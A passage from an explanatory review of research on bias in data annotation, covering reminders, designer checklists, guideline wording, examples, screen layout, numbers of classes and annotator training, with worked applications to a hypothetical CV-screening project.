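The differences between designs were significant only among reflective participants, for whom model feedback had by far the smallest gap. Duan and colleagues conclude that task design has more influence on people who think slowly and deliberately. But the quick participants had a gap of only 5 points in the control group, so there was much less for any design to reduce. It is unclear why reflective people were less fair to begin with. The researchers suggest that quick participants may have read the profiles less carefully, and so may have paid less attention to race.

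Across all participants, the gap was significantly smaller with model feedback than with peer feedback, competing hypotheses or counterfactual thinking. Duan and colleagues do not report a significant difference from the control group, the comparison that matters most to a project deciding whether to add the step.

Counterfactual thinking is the closest of the seven designs to an awareness measure, because it makes people consider whether they would judge a person of another race in the same way. It barely changed the gap in either half. Model feedback may have worked because participants moved their estimates towards those of a model with similar error rates for both races. Peer feedback fits this explanation, since earlier participants had been stricter and those who saw their answers became stricter too. Annotators can copy a fair model without recognising their own bias, but a project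 that already has such a model may not need them.

### Reminders for programmers

A field experiment with programmers instead of annotators also measured a reminder's effect against an outside standard. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to predict people's maths test scores from biographical details like those in job applications. Most were taking a university machine-learning course and did the task as a graded assignment, and 60 were freelancers. Each engineer's program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

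The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

- The first received training data from an unrepresentative sample of people.
- The second received data without this problem.
- The third received the unrepresentative data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the same data and reminder, along with a plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

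Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of its benefit came from engineers with better data working longer and responding more to financial and other incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance rather than bias.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the engineers' programs underestimate women's scores by 5 points on average, and individual errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The mean squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the square of the average error plus the variance, or 5² + 10² = 125. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful and the standard deviation falls to 6, the mean squared error falls to 5² + 6² = 61. The predictions are much more accurate, but they still underestimate women's scores by 5 points on average. Annotators who respond to a warning by working more carefully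 could likewise make fewer random mistakes but discriminate as much as before.

The technical paper, which gave detailed instructions, reduced bias only among engineers who understood its advice. Most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

These results do not transfer directly to annotation, because the engineers' main problem was an unrepresentative sample, not how they interpreted the data. A reminder cannot supply missing data, but it might prompt an annotator to reconsider a label.

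Cowgill and colleagues also compared the engineers with each other and found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less discriminatory programs. However, prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. Two men were more likely than a man and a woman to make similar errors, so averaging the two men's predictions cancelled less of the error. A mixed team can therefore be more accurate even if none of its members is less biased than the others.

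### Attitudes, training and behaviour

The implicit bias test in this experiment measured how readily people associate gender with careers, and courses on unconscious bias aim to weaken such associations. If people with weaker associations do not produce fairer work, a course could improve participants' test scores without changing their decisions. Cowgill and colleagues did not test this directly, because they compared people who already differed and did not train anyone. But their finding on implicit bias is a reason to evaluate a course by the labels annotators produce afterwards, rather than by what they report or score on a test.

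Gautam and Srinath (2024), in *Blind Spots and Biases*, a review of cognitive bias among annotators, recommend training sessions followed by discussions in which annotators compare their interpretations, but cite no trial to support this. Such sessions aim to align interpretations and reveal ambiguities in the guidelines, so they may raise agreement without reducing discrimination. Gautam and Srinath also warn that poorly designed instructions can prime annotators towards a bias.

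### A checklist for the task designer

A reminder leaves it to annotators to notice and correct their own bias. Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, give that responsibility to whoever designs the task. They adapted a checklist that Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony had written for business decisions. Each of its 12 items concerns a different bias:

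| Bias | Question for the designer |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | Could annotators gain something by choosing a particular label? |
| Affect heuristic | Could liking or disliking an item influence its label? |
| Groupthink | Does the task show how other people judged the item? |
| Salience | Could eye-catching information influence the label? |
| Confirmation bias | Could annotators' preconceptions about the items influence them? |
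| Availability bias | Does the task involve people or concepts that evoke stereotypes? |
| Anchoring | Could annotators rely too much on one reference point, such as the first item? |
| Halo effect | Could irrelevant information influence the label? |
| Sunk cost | Do annotators know from the start how long the task will take? |
| Overconfidence | Could annotators overestimate their ability to do the task? |
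| Disaster neglect | Do annotators know the possible consequences of taking part? |
| Loss aversion | Could annotators doubt that they will receive fair pay? |

The last four of these are mostly about who takes the job and how well they do it, rather than discrimination. The question about stereotypes is probably the most useful for the CV project, because it would lead a designer to notice the surnames. The designer could then remove the names before anyone labels a CV, so that fairness no longer depends on each annotator's self-control. The question about groupthink would have raised a concern about the peer feedback in Duan and colleagues' experiment.

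Draws and colleagues advise designers to use the checklist before collecting data, while they can still change the task. If the labels already exist, designers can use it to describe the dataset's likely flaws to future users. To demonstrate the checklist, Draws and colleagues applied it to a project that labelled the viewpoints of search results. They also reviewed three years of crowdsourcing studies from a leading conference, and found that cognitive biases could have affected the vast majority but that researchers rarely assessed or reported them. The review shows that the problem is common, but not that the checklist makes labels fairer.

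A designer who suspects a bias can also measure it. For example, to check whether annotators favour products they like, Draws and colleagues suggest asking how much they like each product and testing whether the answers predict their labels. Hube and colleagues use opinion questions in the same way. According to Draws and colleagues, crowdsourcing has no standard tests for particular biases, so each project has to set its own criterion for when bias is present.

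## What examples and wording in the guidelines do to the labels

The designer's wording of the guidelines can also affect how much labels differ between groups of annotators. Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, had people from four demographic backgrounds label the same sentences under four different guidelines. Argument mining uses software to find arguments in text, for example to monitor public debate.

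### Four definitions of an argument

The 600 sentences came from web documents, half of them about cloning and half about the minimum wage. Annotators decided whether each sentence contained an argument. Jakobsen and colleagues adapted the four guidelines from four earlier projects with similar goals to suit the same sentences. The guidelines differ mainly in how much a sentence must contain to count as an argument.

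The team recruited 1,013 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, in four groups: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each person received one of four guidelines at random and about ten sentences to label. One member of each group labelled each sentence under each guideline, so every sentence received 16 labels.

The table lists the guidelines from least to most demanding, with short descriptive names. The last three columns show whether the labels differed by the annotators' politics, gender and age. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups actually labelled alike.

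| Guideline | What counts | Politics | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | An opinionated claim, whether or not it takes a side on the topic | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Stance | A statement that clearly supports or contests the topic | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 | Not significant |
| Reasoning | Evidence or reasoning for or against the topic | p ≤ 0.0001 | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 |
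| Evidence | Evidence that clearly supports or contests the topic | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.0001 |

Under every guideline except the opinion one, men and conservatives accepted more sentences as arguments than women and liberals did. Conservative men accepted the most, and differed most from liberal women.

One of the sentences reported that the White House had proposed raising the minimum wage to $10.10. All four annotators rejected it under the evidence guideline. Under the reasoning guideline, the two liberals rejected it and the two conservatives called it an argument in favour. With one person per group, a single sentence is weak evidence, but it shows how a guideline's definition can affect whether liberals and conservatives label the same sentence differently.

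Each person supplied about ten labels, so the p-values are probably somewhat too low, as in the dialect experiment. The team also tested each guideline separately. Finding a significant gap under one guideline but not under another doesn't establish that the two gaps differ, though the pattern across the table makes a difference likely.

The opinion guideline had the smallest gap in how often groups accepted sentences, but agreement between the groups was also low. This can happen because groups can accept sentences at the same rate without accepting the same ones. Suppose two groups each accept 60 of 100 sentences, and their choices overlap only as much as chance would predict. They accept the same 36 sentences and reject the same 16, so they agree on 52%, which is the chance level, and kappa is 0. A project that compared only acceptance rates would find no gap and miss the groups' disagreement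 on the other 48 sentences.

### Whether complexity explains the gap

Jakobsen and colleagues found that, under every guideline, agreement was lowest between conservative men and the other groups, including conservative women. This suggests that the gap depends on who the annotators are. The researchers reject the explanation that demanding guidelines produce larger gaps by creating more borderline cases, in which annotators fall back on intuition.

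As further evidence, they trained a language model, BERT, on about 17,000 sentences with labels from one of the earlier projects. They then tested it against each group's new labels using F1, a score that runs from 0 to 1. The difference between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.04 under the opinion guideline, 0.03 under the reasoning guideline and 0.02 under the other two. If complexity were the cause, the opinion guideline should have had the smallest difference, not the largest.

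The model's predictions generally matched conservative men's labels least well. Jakobsen and colleagues suspect that the people who labelled the training data were mostly liberal and female, since liberals' new labels were closest to the original ones under three of the four guidelines. A model can learn one group's idea of what counts as an argument, and they warn that this could lead to discrimination against certain political viewpoints or ways of arguing.

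Complexity is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap in acceptance rates, and Jakobsen and colleagues concede that it may play a part. The only guideline without a significant gap was the least demanding one. The two explanations are also compatible, since a demanding rule may leave more to judgement while people's backgrounds influence how they judge. The experiment cannot show which feature of the guidelines matters, because it tested only four and they also differ in wording, examples and answer options.

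This result qualifies the advice in Stollenwerk's handbook, because a stricter definition is not necessarily clearer. Requiring "evidence" excludes more sentences than requiring an opinion does, but annotators still have to decide what counts as evidence. The term "relevant experience" could cause the same problem in the CV project.

### When examples become templates

Examples can make such terms concrete, but annotators may copy more from them than the designer intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for testing how well models understand language. Crowd workers had written the content, mostly questions, after reading instructions with examples.

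The team looked for the most common phrase pattern in each set of examples and then searched for it in the data. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern, and about 61% of what the crowd workers wrote also contained it. In a dataset about the duration of events, all three examples contained "how long", as did 88% of the questions in the data. For five datasets, the pattern was even more common in the data than in the instructions. These five had relatively many examples, so adding examples may not help if they resemble each other.

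To check whether "how long" is simply the natural way to ask about duration, Parmar and colleagues had graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with or without the examples. For event duration, the dominant pattern appeared in 68% of the questions with examples and 38% without. For the other task, which involves working out whom or what a text refers to, the figures were 32% and 8%. Only ten people took part, but the differences are large and suggest that many people ask "how long" unprompted and that the examples make it more common.

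The patterns also affected models. The team trained models on seven of the datasets, using only questions that contained the dominant pattern. The smaller models averaged 55.9 on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on those without it, a drop of about a quarter. Larger models' scores dropped by 8%. Training on all the data reduced the drops to 7% for smaller models and 3% for larger ones. The test sets contained the same patterns as the training data, so the overall scores overstated the models' ability.

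These crowd workers wrote text rather than choosing between classes, and the study did not measure discrimination. Still, something similar could happen in the CV project. If every example of a "good" CV shows an unbroken career at well-known Swedish companies, annotators may treat that as the standard and reject people who have worked abroad. The guidelines would not state this rule, and the designer might never have intended it.

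Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples and suggest showing each annotator a different random selection from a growing pool. This suits people who write questions, but in a prescriptive project it could lead annotators to apply different standards. Such a project could instead show everyone the same varied set.

### Ballerinas and break-dancers

Meta took this approach with FACET (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 32,000 images that developers can use to test whether vision models work equally well for different people. Annotators assigned the people in the images to 52 classes, such as doctor, guitarist and dancer, and recorded features such as apparent age and skin tone.

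The guidelines included several pictures for each class, such as a ballerina and a break-dancer for "dancer". Each class and feature had at least one example of a person who looked more stereotypically male and at least one of a person who looked more stereotypically female. For skin tone, annotators saw four examples of each of the ten shades on the scale. The team chose varied examples to try to minimise annotators' bias, but did not compare the results with those from a narrower set.

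One of their test results shows the reason for caution. CLIP, a widely used vision model, correctly recognised dancers 21.7 percentage points more often when they looked more stereotypically female. If the annotators had also thought of dancers mainly as ballerinas, they might have left many male break-dancers out of the class. The dataset would then have contained fewer of the cases on which CLIP fails, and the gap would have seemed smaller.

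### The dilemma of listing pitfalls

Varied examples show annotators what belongs in a class, and listed pitfalls show them which mistakes to avoid. A pitfall can be hard to describe when it involves a stereotype that some annotators do not know.

Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in New Zealand, in *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society*. They wanted to measure how language models portray Māori, Pacific people and New Zealanders of European descent. They had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences such as "The Māori person worked as". Three annotators labelled the portrayal of the person in each of 285 texts as positive, negative, neutral or unclear, and noted social stereotypes.

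All three annotators gave the same judgement for only 96 texts, about a third. They were all university-educated men between 20 and 40 who knew New Zealand society, and one was Māori. The instructions defined the task and gave two examples, one about a kind-hearted, helpful person and one about a bully. Few people would need help judging either of those, and the examples didn't show how to judge a text about a "very nice person" whose family had been in contact with the police since an unspecified incident.

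Some cases required a value judgement. If annotators count work as a janitor as a negative portrayal, their labels may show that a model gives Māori low-status jobs, but the annotators are also treating those jobs as shameful. Yogarajan and colleagues suggest that it might be better to look for references to crime or unethical behaviour.

Other cases required local knowledge. In one text, a Māori person earned money by selling land to white people. An annotator unfamiliar with the history of Māori land might see an ordinary sale. Yogarajan and colleagues therefore think some annotators will need training to recognise stereotypes, but they warn against doing this lightly because it exposes people to harmful content. They raise the idea for discussion and did not test such training.

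A list of stereotypes might also introduce annotators to prejudices they had never heard of. If they treat the examples as templates, they may look only for the stereotypes on the list.

The dilemma is less severe in the CV project. The New Zealand annotators had to know the stereotypes in order to find them, whereas people who assess CVs only need to keep stereotypes out of their judgement. The guidelines can often list what to ignore without naming the group it is associated with.

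### A worked entry for the CV project

The following entry addresses the unfounded judgements about phrasing in Horndahl's scenario. It is an invented illustration, for a bookkeeping job that requires a certificate and two years of experience:

> **Pitfall:** Do not mark applicants down for unusual or ungrammatical phrasing, because this job does not require polished writing.<br>
> **Good:** "I work with bookkeeping since four years." The applicant has the certificate and four years of experience.<br>
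> **Not good:** "Bookkeeping has been the common thread in my rewarding career." The applicant has the certificate but only six months of experience.<br>
> **Reason:** The first applicant meets both requirements and the second does not, regardless of how they write.

The better-written application is the weaker one, so an annotator who judges by style gets both examples wrong. Judging by style would mostly harm people who learned Swedish as adults, although the entry does not mention nationality or first language. On their own, the two examples could suggest that fluent applicants tend to be unqualified. Adding a fluent applicant who meets the requirements and a less fluent one who does not would prevent that.

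No experiment described here has tested an entry of this kind. A project could test one by giving it to a random half of its annotators and comparing how often each half rejects qualified applicants with unusual phrasing. The project should also compare how the two halves label fluent applicants, in case the entry makes annotators more lenient with everyone.

### The same guidelines on a different screen

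The layout of the task can change the labels even if the guidelines stay the same. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck et al., 2022) showed this by asking annotators whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. According to a follow-up paper, *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern et al., 2023), annotators who answered both questions on one screen labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive. When the questions were on separate screens, the figures were 46.6% and 35.4% with the hate speech question first, and 39.3% and 33.8% with the offensive language question first.

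For the follow-up, the team took 3,000 tweets from the smaller of the two datasets that Sap and colleagues had examined, and collected new labels from 917 annotators in the United States. Everyone read the same definitions and examples. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts:

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
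| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that this is the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. Annotators could tick both classes on that screen, but some may have settled for one. Seeing the two options together may also have made annotators overthink the difference. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

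Splitting the questions lowered the share of tweets labeled offensive in the first experiment and raised it in the second, so a project cannot correct for its layout with a standard adjustment. Kern and colleagues found no layout that was clearly best and recommend using more than one.

The layout also affected models trained on the labels. When the team tested the models on labels from all five layouts, the one trained on single-screen labels was the least accurate at detecting offensive language. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive tweets, was 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others.

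The order of the items matters too. *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023), a review of research on labelling, reports that annotators in the first experiment were also less likely to call a tweet hateful if they had just seen a more hateful one. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that annotators also became slightly less likely to label tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on. In the CV project, an average application could likewise look worse after an excellent one. Random order would keep this from systematically affecting one group of applicants, but going through the applications group by group could accidentally create a difference between the groups.

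None of these results show whether a layout leads annotators to label one group's tweets more harshly than another's, but they matter for any test of an awareness measure. The share of hate speech labels varied by 6.7 percentage points between layouts, while dialect priming lowered the share of "yes" answers about AAE tweets by 9.4 points. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different questions and tweets. Still, a project that introduces a warning and a new layout at the same time could easily mistake the layout's effect for the warning's.

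## The number of classes and annotator training across 96 reports

Besides clear guidelines, Stollenwerk's handbook recommends using few classes, on the grounds that complicated sets are hard for annotators to follow. Bayerl and Paul (2011) tested this idea in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. They collected 346 agreement figures from 96 reports on annotating language and looked for project features associated with higher or lower agreement.

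### The reports and their weights

Bayerl and Paul reviewed 587 publications and found 326 that reported both an agreement figure and the amount of annotated material. Only three kinds of task had enough reports for a comparison: word-sense disambiguation, in which annotators decide which meaning a word has in a sentence; prosodic transcription, in which they mark features of speech such as stress and intonation; and phonetic transcription, in which they write down the sounds of speech.

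| Task | Average number of classes | Average number of annotators | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-sense disambiguation | 7.3 | 3.9 | 78% |
| Prosodic transcription | 4.5 | 6.7 | 86% |
| Phonetic transcription | 20.8 | 2.7 | 75% |

The figures are raw percentages, because too few reports gave kappa. They averaged 81% but ranged from 13% to 100%.

A figure from thousands of items is more precise than one from fifty, so Bayerl and Paul gave it more weight. They also assumed that agreement differs between projects for reasons unrelated to the number of items, and added an estimate of this variation to the uncertainty of every figure:

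weight = 1 / (sampling variance + variance between figures)

Suppose one figure has a sampling variance of 0.01 and another 0.10. If the weights used only sampling variance, the first would count ten times as much as the second. Adding a variance between figures of 0.5 makes the weights 1/0.51 and 1/0.60, so the first counts only about 1.2 times as much. This keeps a few very large projects from dominating the result.

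Some reports contributed several figures, for example one for experts and one for novices. Bayerl and Paul repeated the analysis without 23 figures that came from the same data as others, and every significant effect remained. But figures from one report can still share annotators and guidelines, so the p-values are probably somewhat too low.

### How much agreement fell

In all three tasks, projects with more classes had lower agreement. The standardised coefficient β was −0.29 for word-sense disambiguation (excluding one outlying study), −0.21 for prosodic transcription and −0.22 for phonetic transcription. It measures how many standard deviations agreement changes when the number of classes rises by one standard deviation.

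The coefficients for all three tasks together are uncertain because the paper reports them inconsistently. In the text, β is −0.28 for the number of classes and −0.09 for the number of annotators, but the table of results has these values the other way round. The paper's summary does not resolve this, as it states only that agreement fell as either number rose. The summary also wrongly ranks phonetic transcription, which had the lowest average agreement, as the highest.

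The text is probably right. It reports −0.09 for an analysis of 334 figures, which is the total from the separate analyses of annotator numbers (114, 138 and 82). An overall value of −0.28 for classes is also closer to −0.29, −0.21 and −0.22 than −0.09 is.

Even −0.28 is a modest effect. The number of classes accounts for about 8% of the variation in agreement (the square of −0.28), and for less than 1% where the figure is −0.09. One standard deviation was also a large change, about 4.5 classes in the first two tasks and 23 in phonetic transcription. Based on this relationship alone, a project that drops a single class could expect little improvement in agreement.

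### Harder choices or fewer lucky matches

Bayerl and Paul suggest that extra classes make the work harder because annotators have to keep more options in mind and the differences between options tend to be finer. But they warn that part of the effect may be statistical, because annotators who guess are less likely to agree by chance when there are more classes.

To see how large this part can be, suppose two annotators each know the right answer for 70% of the items, independently of each other, and otherwise guess evenly among equally common classes. They both know the answer for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the items and agree on those. On the other 51%, at least one is guessing, and their answers match half the time with two classes and a tenth of the time with ten.

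| | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Both know the answer | 49% | 49% |
| At least one guesses, and they match | 51% × 1/2 = 25.5% | 51% × 1/10 = 5.1% |
| Raw agreement | 74.5% | 54.1% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 10% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Raw agreement differs by 20 percentage points even though the annotators know the same amount in both cases. Kappa removes the difference because it corrects for chance. Bayerl and Paul therefore expect that a meta-analysis of kappa values would find a smaller effect of the number of classes, or none, unless the additional classes were also harder to tell apart. They had too few kappa values to test this.

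However, real annotators may not guess evenly. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), more than 300 people compared the lengths of bars on a screen, with two, four, six or eight bars to choose from. The two longest bars differed by only a few pixels, and the others were clearly shorter. Raw agreement hardly changed with the number of options (70.1% with two, 67.8% with four, 67.6% with six and 68.6% with eight), because people who were unsure guessed between the two longest bars and ignored the rest. Agreement varied much more with difficulty, falling from 84.4% for the easiest comparisons to 52.3% for the hardest.

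This also shows that correcting for chance can mislead. One measure, which assumes that people guess each class equally often, rose from 0.40 with two bars to 0.64 with eight, although people had become barely more reliable. Cohen's kappa changed little with the number of bars but fell from 0.37 to 0.04 when almost all the correct answers belonged to one class. A project that compares two sets of classes should therefore report raw agreement as well as kappa, and look at which classes annotators confuse.

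### Many classes or similar classes

Long lists of classes usually contain finer distinctions, so a meta-analysis cannot separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of how similar they are. Brown, Rood and Palmer (2010) separated the two experimentally in *Number or Nuance*, using 40 English verbs. They first compared two dictionaries of meanings. For the verb "control", the detailed dictionary has eight meanings, including having authority over something and influencing people skilfully. The broader one has two, and treats these examples as the same meaning. Pairs of annotators labelled about 70 examples of each verb. They agreed on 91% of examples with the broad meanings, which averaged 6.2 per verb, and on 56% with the detailed ones, which averaged 14.6.

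That comparison favors the broad meanings because high agreement was partly a requirement of their design. Their creators tested each set on a sample and revised it, up to two times, if annotators agreed on less than 90%.

In the second experiment, Brown and colleagues kept the fineness of the meanings constant and changed only their number. They selected examples of each verb's most common broad meaning. One pair of annotators chose from all the detailed meanings, and another pair chose only from those that belonged to the broad meaning, an average of 5.6 per verb, or about nine fewer. Agreement was 59% with the full list and 53% with the short one, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). As in the experiment with bars, the removed options were mostly ones that people could easily rule out, and the remaining ones were hard to tell apart. After a third experiment,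 which compared broad and detailed meanings in lists of similar length, Brown and colleagues concluded that only fineness limits agreement.

Zou, Ye and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Revisiting Classification Taxonomy for Grammatical Errors*. Three annotators applied four existing sets of classes to the same learner English. Average kappa was 0.73 with 20 classes, 0.80 with 23, 0.71 with 30 and 0.63 with more than 60, so agreement was lowest with the largest set but not highest with the smallest. Some classes in the largest set overlap. "My sisters very pretty", for example, fits both "simple predicate missing: be" and "be missing". Despite its size, that set covered only 16% of the errors.

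When classes form a scale, most disagreement can be between neighbouring classes. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), where volunteers and researchers labelled images, pairs of annotators chose the same one of five classes 47% of the time and were at most one class apart 79% of the time. They often confused "cloudy" with "obscured", even though written rules distinguished the two. When the study reduced the labels to "good" and "poor", annotators matched a reference annotator on 89% to 93% of the images. This range is not directly comparable with the earlier figures, which come from pairs of ordinary annotators.

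Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) could check accuracy as well as agreement in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* because professional fact-checkers had already assessed its 180 political statements. Crowd workers in the United States judged how true each statement was on a scale with 3, 6 or 101 levels. Each worker used only one scale, and ten workers judged each statement on each scale. The choice of scale did not affect the quality of the judgements, but the workers' backgrounds influenced how they judged.

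For the CV project, these results suggest checking which classes annotators confuse before considering the number of classes. Merging "strong" and "very strong" would probably raise agreement, but deleting a class for applications in the wrong file format would not if annotators never confused it with another class.

### What broad classes can hide

Merging classes after annotation can never lower the raw agreement between two annotators, because annotators who chose the same narrow class still agree after it is merged into a broader one. But merging also loses detail that can matter for detecting discrimination.

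*The Perfect Victim* (Habba, Keydar and colleagues, 2023) studies how Israeli judges describe the credibility of victims in sexual violence cases. Annotators sorted statements from verdicts into eight narrow classes, which the researchers grouped into four broad ones. Five annotators labelled the same 25 statements as a test. On average, they matched the majority's label 72% of the time with the broad classes and 54% with the narrow ones.

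One narrow class, which accounted for 9% of the labels, covers statements that a victim is credible because she does not seem vengeful or is not making a false accusation. Habba and colleagues interpret such statements as echoing the myth that false accusations are common, even though the judge believed the victim. Using only the broad classes would make the labels more reliable, but it would group these statements with those that simply call the testimony clear and authentic, hiding part of what the researchers wanted to find.

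Broad classes can also change whom a bias harms. Suppose annotators grade CVs from 1 to 5 and consistently give applicants with foreign surnames one grade too low. The project then merges the grades into two classes, with 4 and 5 counting as "good". An applicant who deserves a 5 but gets a 4 is still classed as "good", while one who deserves a 4 but gets a 3 is now rejected. Whether the overall result is fairer depends on how many applicants are close to the boundary, which annotator agreement does not measure.

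### Judging a whole answer or one sentence

A project can also simplify the task by asking about a smaller piece of text, without changing the number of classes. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CQA-EVAL*, using answers to 100 medical questions from real patients. Each question had one answer from doctors and two from the language models GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six doctors, in two groups of three, rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time.

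Annotators rated whether the answer was correct, whether it was relevant to the question, and whether it mentioned risks. The table shows their agreement on each, measured with a version of kappa. The sentence ratings have two values because the researchers processed them in two ways.

| Question | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevant | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
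| Mentions risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

A doctor can check a factual claim on its own, but relevance often depends on how the sentences in an answer fit together. Bologna and colleagues therefore recommend rating correctness sentence by sentence and relevance for the whole answer. Agreement about risks was low with both methods, perhaps because annotators had to notice what an answer left out.

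Rating single sentences instead of whole answers also changed which answers scored highest. When doctors rated whole answers for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, other doctors' answers scored 0.78, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they rated single sentences, the doctors' answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. The doctors' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that annotators had mistaken length for quality. Alternatively, the short answers may have left out something important, which annotators can't detect by rating single sentences.

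If the researchers are right, the narrower question reduced a bias as well as disagreement. The CV project could similarly ask separately whether the applicant has the certificate and two years of experience, instead of whether the CV is "good". The annotator's impression of the applicant's style would then have less influence on the answer. Annotation would take longer if the number of questions grew. Doctors took an average of 460 seconds per answer to rate six sentences, compared with 239 to rate the whole answer, though rating three sentences gave similar results to rating six in about half the time.

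### What training adds

Bayerl and Paul found a clearer difference for training than for the number of classes. Agreement averaged 81% in projects that trained their annotators and 70% in those that reported no training. It also rose with the amount:

| Training | Average agreement | Agreement figures | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive, such as two days to several months | 86% | 28 | 5 |
| Light, such as a short introduction or one day | 75% | 40 | 7 |
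| None | 70% | 32 | 11 |

The relation between training and agreement varied by task. In prosodic transcription, average agreement was 93% with intensive training and 83% with either light training (a short introduction) or none. In phonetic transcription, it was 78% with intensive training, 67% with light training and 26% with none, but the last average comes from only three figures. For word-sense disambiguation, the differences were not significant, and very few figures came from projects with training.

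These comparisons are between projects, and training was not assigned at random. A team that trains its annotators for weeks may also write better guidelines or hire more careful annotators. Agreement also varied with a project's purpose. Studies of how well people can agree often used untrained annotators and averaged 74% agreement. Projects that needed data for automatic annotation averaged 86%, but teams generally regard less than 80% as too low for training a model and may not publish such results. Only about a third of the reports said whether annotators had received training.

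Bayerl and Paul also cite research on language tests in which the effects of training faded. They recommend checking agreement regularly and retraining annotators when necessary.

Training teaches annotators to apply the trainer's interpretation, whether or not it is fair. Suppose half the annotators in the CV project regard a two-year career break as a sign of low commitment and the other half ignore it. A trainer who shares the first view could teach everyone to apply it, which would raise agreement but also lead the project to reject more qualified parents. A trainer with the opposite view could raise agreement by the same amount while removing the bias. We cannot tell which of these happened from the difference between 70% and 86%.

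### Larger groups and mixed expertise

Agreement also fell as the number of annotators grew, with β at −0.24 for word-sense disambiguation and −0.29 for prosodic transcription. Phonetic transcription showed a weak, non-significant effect in the other direction. Bayerl and Paul still recommend at least five annotators when quality is critical and three or four for other tasks. Two annotators may agree simply because both missed a reading that a third would have noticed, so agreement in a larger group is stronger evidence.

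The results for expertise are a bigger problem for anyone who relies on agreement. In prosodic transcription, groups of experts and groups of novices both averaged 87% agreement, but mixed groups averaged 78%. Experts and novices apparently applied different standards. Unless both were legitimate, at least one group was labelling something other than what the project intended, despite its high agreement. Across all three tasks, however, the difference between mixed and uniform groups was only three points and not significant.

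For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five annotators looked for arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches with the same guidelines, mainly because the batches had different annotators. Reducing three classes to two raised agreement in every batch, but only from 0.753 to 0.759 in the batch with the highest agreement.

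None of the three tasks in the meta-analysis concerned discrimination. Disagreement about a vowel or a word's meaning is a reasonable sign that something has gone wrong, and most ways of reducing it are harmless. In the CV project, disagreement could instead come from the one annotator who does not share the others' distrust of foreign surnames. To raise agreement, Bayerl and Paul recommend few classes, intensive training and annotators with similar expertise. Choosing annotators with similar expertise conflicts with the handbook's advice to involve people with different experience. But Bayerl and Paul also recommend mixing experts and novices early in a project, when their disagreements can still expose weaknesses in the guidelines.

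## Removing and merging classes in three projects

If annotators keep disagreeing after a project has improved its guidelines, the classes themselves may be the cause. The Swedish Public Employment Service ran into this problem when it built a model to find information in job advertisements, such as the skills an employer wants. *Annotated Job Ads with Named Entity Recognition* (Stollenwerk, Fastlund and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team started with 16 classes and ended with 10.

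### Three signs and three remedies

The annotators marked words and phrases inside each advertisement, so they had to decide where each phrase began and ended and which class it belonged to. In one advertisement mentioned in Stollenwerk's handbook, the employer asks for experience with "advanced multi-operation machines". One annotator might include the word "advanced" and another might not. Agreement was very low in the first trials.

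Five people labelled the advertisements in batches, and the team trained a new model after each batch. The handbook gives three signs that a class is causing trouble:

- The annotators keep having difficult discussions about it.
- Their agreement on it stays low.
- The model's performance on it stays low.

The team changed the classes only if a problem persisted over several batches, since annotators often improve with practice. It then had three remedies. The examples in the table are invented:

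| Remedy | Example | What happens to existing labels |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the class | "Company values" disappears | The phrases become unlabelled |
| Absorb it into another class | "Certificate" becomes part of "education" | "Certificate" changes to "education" |
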